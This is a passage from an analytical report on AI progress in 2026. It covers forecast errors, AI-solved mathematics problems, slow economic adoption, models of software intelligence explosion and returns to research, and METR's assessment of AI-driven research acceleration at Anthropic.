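| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
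| Work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had expected more progress than most of the panel, but he still thought FrontierMath scores would not reach 97% until 2030. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But its creators estimate that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

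Forecasts for 2025 alone were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath and an actual result of 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They expected 60% on OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, but the best model reached 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, their forecast was 20 points too low. The largest errors on Todd's list are in forecasts for 2026.

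One of the two reasons Todd gives for the errors is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so many forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Those forecasts would have been too low even if the faster trend had merely continued. The errors are therefore good evidence that the faster trend lasted, but weak evidence of further acceleration.

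The other reason is that Todd, like many people, read percentage scores as if every point represented the same improvement. On the S-shaped curve that relates ability to scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% over the period of the 2025 forecasts. An equal improvement on that curve would have brought it to about 96% a year later, close to what happened. But this result depends heavily on the starting score. The 2% dates from just before OpenAI's o3, which scored 24%, and starting from 24% gives only 60%.

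Cotra's forecasts of time horizons show how quickly expectations can change. The January median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which already allowed for a faster recent trend, since the long-run trend implied slightly under 20. Seven weeks later Cotra guessed over 100 hours, partly because agents had built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), jobs that would take a person weeks or months. But those jobs came with unusually exact specifications, and METR's November result was much closer to the January forecast, so the revision may have been a larger mistake than the original forecast.

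Almost nobody anticipated the progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd later put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, although Todd notes that formally validating it could take several years.

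### Open problems in mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and checked when each had been resolved. In the six months before December 2026, 32 of the top 100 fell, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year had been four. AI systems found some of the solutions by themselves, and mathematicians found others with heavy help from AI.

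An older estimate of the normal rate is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that half of any group of notable ones remain open after about 100 years. At that rate, of 100 open problems, mathematicians would resolve about 21 in 34 years and about one-third of a problem in six months. The recent pace is roughly 90 times higher. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its estimate, but no plausible correction would remove a gap of that size.

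The count of newly solved problems can rise much faster than mathematical ability, so it does not show that AI became 90 times better at mathematics. Generations of mathematicians failed to solve the famous open problems, so most of them are beyond the best that people could do. A system that improves steadily will solve almost none of them until it passes that level, and may then solve many within months. The count could also fall sharply once the easier ones are solved, even if the models keep improving at the same speed.

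OpenAI's release of 6 October shows how quickly a company can now work through such a backlog. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, and the paper very roughly estimates the cost per result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the whole effort cost at most about $4 million.

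Only a minority of the solutions are counterexamples, which computers might be better than people at finding. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's results. In djbinder's top 300, they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade.

This is the clearest case of AI progress without precedent, and it comes from mathematics, where computers can check the answers. If AI progress is a series of gains in separate domains, we would expect the biggest surprise in a field like this. That account fits less well with the breadth of OpenAI's results, which cover most of the broad areas of mathematics.

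### Capability and adoption

The effects outside mathematics have been small so far. Aaronson (2026, *The Mathocalypse*) knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but the gain is so slight that Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. Aaronson thinks people who object to this misunderstand mathematics, because new mathematical ideas tend to find uses later, once people have understood them.

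The wider economy shows a similar delay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen by 2.1% in a year, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment, and notes that most forecasters correctly predicted this.

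*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products. Each has its own speed, and adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations can change. The essay compares AI with electricity. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. On this view, the time horizon of AI models could double every four months while most companies needed years to reorganise a single department.

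The small size of the expected gains also largely explains why productivity statistics have changed little. If AI cuts the time for each task it assists by 30%, assisting 5.7% of work tasks saves 1.7% of all working time, spread over the several years it took to reach that level. Productivity figures vary by more than that from year to year for other reasons. If the share rose to 12% by 2027, as Todd forecast, AI would save another 1.9% of working time, which would be easier to detect.

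The modest statistics are therefore evidence of adoption, and only indirectly of capability. They would look much the same if models were improving very fast but few companies had reorganised around them, or if benchmark gains had little practical use. Revenue helps distinguish these two cases, since customers are unlikely to spend $100 billion a year on tools that don't work. That sum is still only about a third of one percent of US GDP.

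Revenue growth also appears to be accelerating. Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If OpenAI started with revenue of 9 and grew 3.5-fold a year, and Anthropic started with 1 and grew tenfold, their combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changed.

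In the spring, Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it made up most of the market. Its growth has since slowed. Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, after growing 144% the quarter before. Growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by about 4.7 in a year, which is still extraordinary for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue but much closer to OpenAI's pace.

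Delays in adoption are probably shortest inside the AI companies, which can use a model before anyone else and already employ people who know how it works. Some sceptics doubt this matters. In Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter point out that a language model's parameters are fixed once training ends, so nothing it does afterwards makes it smarter. They are right about individual models, but the companies start new training runs every few months, and the staff who prepare them now work with the previous model.

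## How takeoff speed depends on AI improving AI

A company that uses each model to help build the next creates a feedback loop, which could speed up progress even if the company stopped hiring people and buying chips. How far this would go depends on how much extra research each further improvement takes. People argued about that long before language models could do research, and the usual definitions of slow and fast takeoff come from their debate.

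### Slow and fast takeoff

The best-known test comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which defines a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles within a four-year period before the first year in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% at the time, so even a slow takeoff would be dramatic. In effect, a takeoff is slow if moderately powerful AI transforms the economy before extremely powerful AI arrives.

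Older definitions collected by AI Impacts use elapsed time, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using economic output as a proxy for takeoff speed. One obvious reason to doubt this proxy is the delay between AI gaining a capability and people adopting it. A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, avoids this problem by measuring the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

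### The evidence for a sudden jump and for a gradual one

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned this into a question about returns, asking whether an AI that improves AI gains enough ability from each improvement to make the next one at least as quickly.

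Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly because a small share of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. If each neutron had led to an average of 1.0006 immediate neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, better software resembles the immediate neutrons, since a company can use it at once, whereas better chips require new factories.

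Yudkowsky's evidence for a high return comes from human evolution; the reactor is only an illustration. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more evolution. He concedes that this comparison is extremely oversimplified. Humans later invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains, changes an AI could make to itself.

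Christiano argued from the ordinary history of technology that someone will usually build a slightly worse version of something before the thing itself, because the worse version is easier to build. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy. On this view, chimpanzees are a poor example of a slightly worse version of humans, because evolution never selected them for usefulness. AI developers do select for usefulness, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly.

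Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speeds at length in 2021. Yudkowsky argued that a design with 95% of the necessary ideas may have almost none of the effect, as with aircraft before the Wright brothers, and that regulation would keep early AI from showing up in economic output. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that they differed partly in degree, since Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely but still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast one.

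Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have earned large revenues, which fits Christiano's expectation that weaker systems would be valuable. But AI has had no large effect on GDP, as Yudkowsky predicted for early systems. Neither fact shows what happens when AI does most AI research, and a quantitative model helps with that question.

### The simplest feedback model

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

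*S = R^r*

The exponent *r*, the return to research, is the number of times software doubles when accumulated effort doubles once. It is low if new ideas quickly get harder to find or if researchers often duplicate each other's work.

Now suppose AI does all the research, so effort arrives at a rate proportional to *S*. Doubling *S* requires multiplying *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the previous one. But after each doubling, the AI supplies effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

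With *r* at 0.5, each doubling requires four times as much effort as the last, but that effort accumulates twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. With *r* at 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. With *r* at 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
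|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 16 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 2 years | 25 years |
| 1 | Same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3 months | 3.3 years |

If *r* is 2, even infinitely many doublings would take only 3.4 years in total. Growth is then hyperbolic, but real software must hit some limit before completing them all. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate that limit at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains, or about 20 to 53 doublings. Even an explosion would then be the steep part of an S-curve that levels off at that limit.

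Whether *r* is above or below 1 matters greatly in the long run but would be hard to notice at first. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 14 months at *r* = 0.8 and 11 months at *r* = 1.2.

We can't tell from past exponential growth which side of the threshold AI is on. So far *R* has grown largely because companies hired more people and bought more chips. If hiring and chip purchases double *R* every year, software improves by a factor of 1.4 a year when *r* is 0.5 and by a factor of 4 when *r* is 2, and both trends are exponential. Progress could therefore follow a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart and still fade once companies stopped adding people and chips.

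### Published estimates of the return to research

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the returns to research, *r*, as crucial for the pace of AI development. Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. For example, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses annual growth of about 2.5-fold in efficiency and about 2.4-fold in research staff, which gives an *r* of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

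Tadepalli compares this with four earlier sets of estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the pace of progress in several fields. Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, used computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess. The most recent estimates are from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
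|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that with *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress. What takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks. The timing is sensitive to the inputs. In the simple model above, if efficiency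 at first doubles every eight months, a tenfold rise takes 1.8 years with *r* at 1.9 and 5.2 years with *r* at 1.2.

The data behind all these estimates are weak. Ho and Whitfill point out that researchers often have only average growth rates and must assume that software progress was steady, which is a poor assumption when there are breaks such as the arrival of reasoning models. Most estimates also measure how much compute it takes to train a model to a given level, but the number of automated researchers a company can run on a fixed stock of chips depends on how much compute it takes to run the model.

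Tadepalli's preferred measure does track running costs. From the prices of openly available models, Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a science benchmark falls 3.2-fold a year, which on its own would put *r* at 1.36. Because this estimate comes from a few models over a short period, Tadepalli averages it with three estimates based on training, which lowers *r* to 1.07. Published rates of efficiency progress differ by up to tenfold, so nobody can yet say with confidence which side of the threshold AI is on.

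### The objection that experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, but the simple model treats research as only thinking. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by 100 and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might be waiting to run an experiment.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions. Economists often use this formula, here with equal weights for computing power *K* and labour *L*:

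*effort = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ*

The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows 100-fold and computing power stays fixed.

| *σ* | Research effort grows | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | No growth |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 30 times | None |

If *σ* is below 1, there is a limit that no amount of labour can overcome, so the feedback must eventually stop however high *r* is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated *σ* from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two versions of its model. Labour readily replaces computing power in the basic version, but *σ* is close to zero in the version that allows for experiments growing with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research computing, so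 the choice between the versions depends mostly on how AI research works.

Reliance on computing power can weaken the feedback even when *σ* is exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill use yearly logarithmic growth rates of 1.1 for software, 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for computing power. Dividing software growth by staff growth gives an *r* of about 1.3. But if computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew by 1.15 a year, and *r* falls to 0.96. With the number of chips fixed, only the remaining third of effort can grow with the AI workforce, so the effective return is a third of 0.96, or about 0.32. Each doubling would then take more than four times as long as the last.

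The result depends on the assumed share. With the share of 0.20 that Douglas and Verstyuk use for research organisations, the same calculation gives 0.94, just below the threshold. AI companies probably spend a much larger share on computing than a typical research organisation does, which favours the lower figure. However, a company's current spending may not indicate how well it could adapt if labour became nearly free.

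Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Experiments with little computing power may become less and less informative about what works in the largest models. But researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and a much larger workforce might find better ways to do so. Scaling laws like the formula for pre-training loss show that such extrapolation is possible for some quantities. They are less helpful for a new design whose advantage appears only at full size.

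Training also takes time. The longest runs last at least three months, which is how long the fifth doubling takes in the earlier table when *r* is 2. Companies could avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a finished model through post-training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement that can produce.

### When some research still needs people

The simple model also assumes that enough weak researchers can do the work of one excellent researcher. Tadepalli rejects this because it is implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

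Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both must improve fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

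Tadepalli measures capability by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Excluding the part of the trend that came from more computing power, the return on capability is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. The return on efficiency is the 1.07 given earlier. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns that this 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

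The high return on capability depends on Tadepalli's assumption that only length makes a task difficult, which the domain-by-domain account disputes. Under this assumption, a model with a 27-hour horizon can do everything that takes a person less than 27 hours. But a model that can program for days may still be unable to decide which of two projects to pursue, even if a person could decide in an afternoon. METR found that models did worse on judgment tasks than on checkable work, which suggests that such gaps exist.

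Even so, research could speed up a great deal before the tasks that AI can't do stopped the acceleration. Suppose a tenth of research work always needs people, and AI does the rest instantly. The staff could then concentrate on that tenth. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, total output could rise at most tenfold. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, with Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, the limit would be about 370 times. That elasticity comes from a model of AI automation in general, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on how strongly the hardest research tasks would hold back the others.

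### What this means for the two accounts

A plateau in base models would lower *r*, because some research effort would stop producing improvements. Suppose *r* is 1.2 and half of the doublings come from better pre-training. If those gains ended and researchers found nothing equally productive to do instead, *r* would fall to 0.6, and each doubling would take 1.6 times as long as the last. So if the domain-by-domain account is right that base models have plateaued, a fast takeoff is less likely. However, base models began improving again in 2026, which is evidence against a plateau.

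The feedback needs only AI that is good at AI research, so slow progress in law, management or nursing would not have the same effect. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other fields. It is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own work. An agent can change a training method, run the training and see whether the loss falls. In biology, it would have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments.

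AI research may therefore be one of the domains in which reinforcement learning works best. Gains confined to programming, mathematics and machine learning could then start the feedback, and domain-by-domain progress would lead to a fast takeoff. The resulting AI might be superhuman at improving software long before it could run a company. The world economy might hardly change during that phase, so Christiano's test would not detect it.

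The usual reply is that checkable work is only part of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that current benchmarks focus on software engineering and neglect generating and choosing research ideas. Automated researchers that pursue short-term score gains might produce many small improvements but miss the next advance comparable to reasoning training.

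Some evidence goes against this reply. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two ideas is easier than thinking of a good one, but it is a large part of what senior researchers do, and AI systems can be trained to do it by scoring their predictions against the eventual results.

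How easily AI research can be checked depends partly on computing power. A unit test takes almost none, but checking an idea for a better base model may take a training run. If small runs predict large ones well, automated researchers can test thousands of ideas and learn from the results. If only a full-sized run is reliable, each check costs millions of dollars and takes months, so judgment about what to try becomes more valuable. The objections about computing power and judgment therefore both depend largely on how well small runs predict large ones.

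### Observations that would settle it

The most informative measurement would be how fast the best models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. To calculate *r* from it, researchers would also need to know how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and running automated researchers.

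Companies could test the bottlenecks more directly with internal experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and studying whether findings from small runs hold in larger ones. A company could vary the amount of AI labour in the same way. The table shows roughly what results to expect in each case.

| Observation | Self-sustaining feedback | Limited by computing power | Limited by human judgment |
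|---|---|---|---|
| More AI labour, same computing budget | Much faster progress | Little change | Little change |
| Larger computing budget, same staff and AI | Some gain | Large gain | Small gain |
| Gains found in small runs | Mostly hold in large ones | Often disappear in large ones | Hold, but few ideas are important |
| Researchers' working time | Falls for every kind of task | Goes into rationing experiments | Moves to choosing and judging projects |

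Companies could collect some of this evidence without running an experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that they record how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, and how they divide computing power between uses. If researchers stop writing code and later spend less time choosing projects, and progress does not slow, human judgment is probably not what limits it. Leading AI companies already publish some figures on how far they have automated their research, but they choose what to report, and the coverage is uneven.

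## Measurements of AI research speeding up

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much AI had contributed. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

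According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

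### What METR could examine

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR also held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse requests and that METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

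Brinsa also gives an example of how much a public version can leave out. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic estimated that AI boosted its research by less than a factor of 2. The confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was probably too high, but also that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

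### One jump or a steeper line

The main evidence outsiders can examine is a plot of scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR placed each unreleased model at the date most employees gained access to it, then compared the slopes before and after October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

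The rival explanation is that a single much larger model from Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, raised scores once without changing the pace of progress. Both explanations can fit the data up to the jump and shortly after it, but they imply different scores later. The table uses slopes close to those in METR's plot, 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards, and an invented jump of 7 points after six months. In the last column, the slope after the jump is 1.63 times the old one.

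| Months after October 2025 | Steeper line | Jump only | Jump, then steeper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 21.8 | 18.3 | 20.6 |
| 12 | 29.0 | 22.0 | 26.7 |

The first two columns differ by 7 points after a year, so the newest models are the best test. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump. Including the unreleased models undermines that case and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to METR, one of the unreleased models on the plot, "Model 3 Early", was a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2.

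The third column is much harder to rule out. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the plot in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. The ratio is 1.69 if the new model is allowed ten weeks to affect research. In these refits, a larger model explains part of what METR measured, but Anthropic's progress still sped up by well over half.

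Another of dprkay's refits leaves out the Mythos models. The remaining models improved by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line, so the acceleration isn't confined to the largest models. It may still have started with them, since developers can train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. If so, the smaller models are catching up, and their faster pace can't last, because they would soon overtake the larger ones.

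All of these lines are based on few models with wide error bars, and the unreleased models add less information than the same number of independent models would. Two of them have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay thinks they are versions of the same pre-trained models. dprkay estimates that the current pace is about twice the old one, but was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

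The estimated speed-up depends more on the choice of index than on the choice of line. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In the spring, Todd noted a similar discrepancy for Mythos Preview, which was far ahead of the trend on Anthropic's index but about on trend in outside estimates of its ECI. A twofold speed-up at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a much smaller one at the industry's frontier.

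### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR says it has no decisive evidence on AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring as a major cause, and another favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

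Ruling out training compute leaves another kind of computing power, the kind researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for this cuts AI's share to below 50%, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

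*software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

Suppose AI makes labour three times as productive. That alone would make software progress 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. If the company also triples its research compute, progress becomes three times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. AI then accounts for 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

Forecasts need to distinguish speedups due to AI from those due to extra computing power, even though AI could be credited with both because faster researchers made the extra computing power worth buying. A better model makes every researcher more productive at once, whereas research compute triples only if someone pays for the chips or takes them from another use.

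The other main challenge comes from nostalgebraist, who suggests that Anthropic simply got large-scale reasoning training to work a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's earlier speed-up, because agents were not good enough then. Outsiders cannot rule out nostalgebraist's explanation without the redacted evidence. Cotra and Denain measured a sharp fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss that also coincided with better agents, but gw attributes it mostly to delays in human research and scaling.

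### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, and research needs experiments as well as labour. The table uses Greenblatt's formula, on the assumptions that research compute is fixed and that half of the earlier progress came from better software.

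| Speed-up of labour | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 times | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also gives eightfold as the speed-up needed to double progress. By its demanding definition, AI speeds up labour fourfold if a company would be equally happy with no AI but employees who fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings and thinking. In April 2026, the post considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were achieving even a fourfold speed-up.

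Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure. Cotra estimates that software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, and widens this range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the required labour speed-up to around 10 times after several months. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

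In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave estimates of the speedup as high as 12-fold in October. METR gave the polls little weight because respondents had put little thought into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, citing its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

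### Developer trials, code and experiments

METR had good reason to distrust such polls. In a trial it published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

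That result is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes data from a second trial, which began in 2025. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New participants needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Fair comparisons get harder as AI becomes more useful, because fewer developers are willing to work without it. In this trial, many held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others would not take part at all, so these figures probably understate the benefit.

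Companies can count code much more easily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Extra lines can be longer solutions to the same problem or tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

Even if every line of code were useful, research would speed up less than coding. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The week's work then takes 65% of the time it used to, so the researcher is about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be less than 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before.

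In September, OpenAI published measurements of its own research organisation. In mid-August, its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time in total than humans worked. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

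An hour of agent time does not equal an hour of a researcher's time. OpenAI also had much more computing power in 2026 than the year before, which alone would allow more experiments. The figures cover some activities much better than others. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

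Posts to one of OpenAI's main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help became less frequent over the year, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where these requests went instead. One team stopped holding help sessions entirely. This suggests that agents removed an actual delay. A count of code cannot show that, so the decline in posts may be the more informative measurement. OpenAI's November figures on delegated tasks are consistent with this, with higher success rates in October than in March.

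### Tests of research judgment

If experiments are the bottleneck, choosing better ones would help more than writing code faster. If AI made every experiment twice as informative, the effect in Greenblatt's formula would be the same as doubling research compute, and software progress would speed up by a factor of 1.37. AI could then ease the shortage of compute as well as the shortage of labour.

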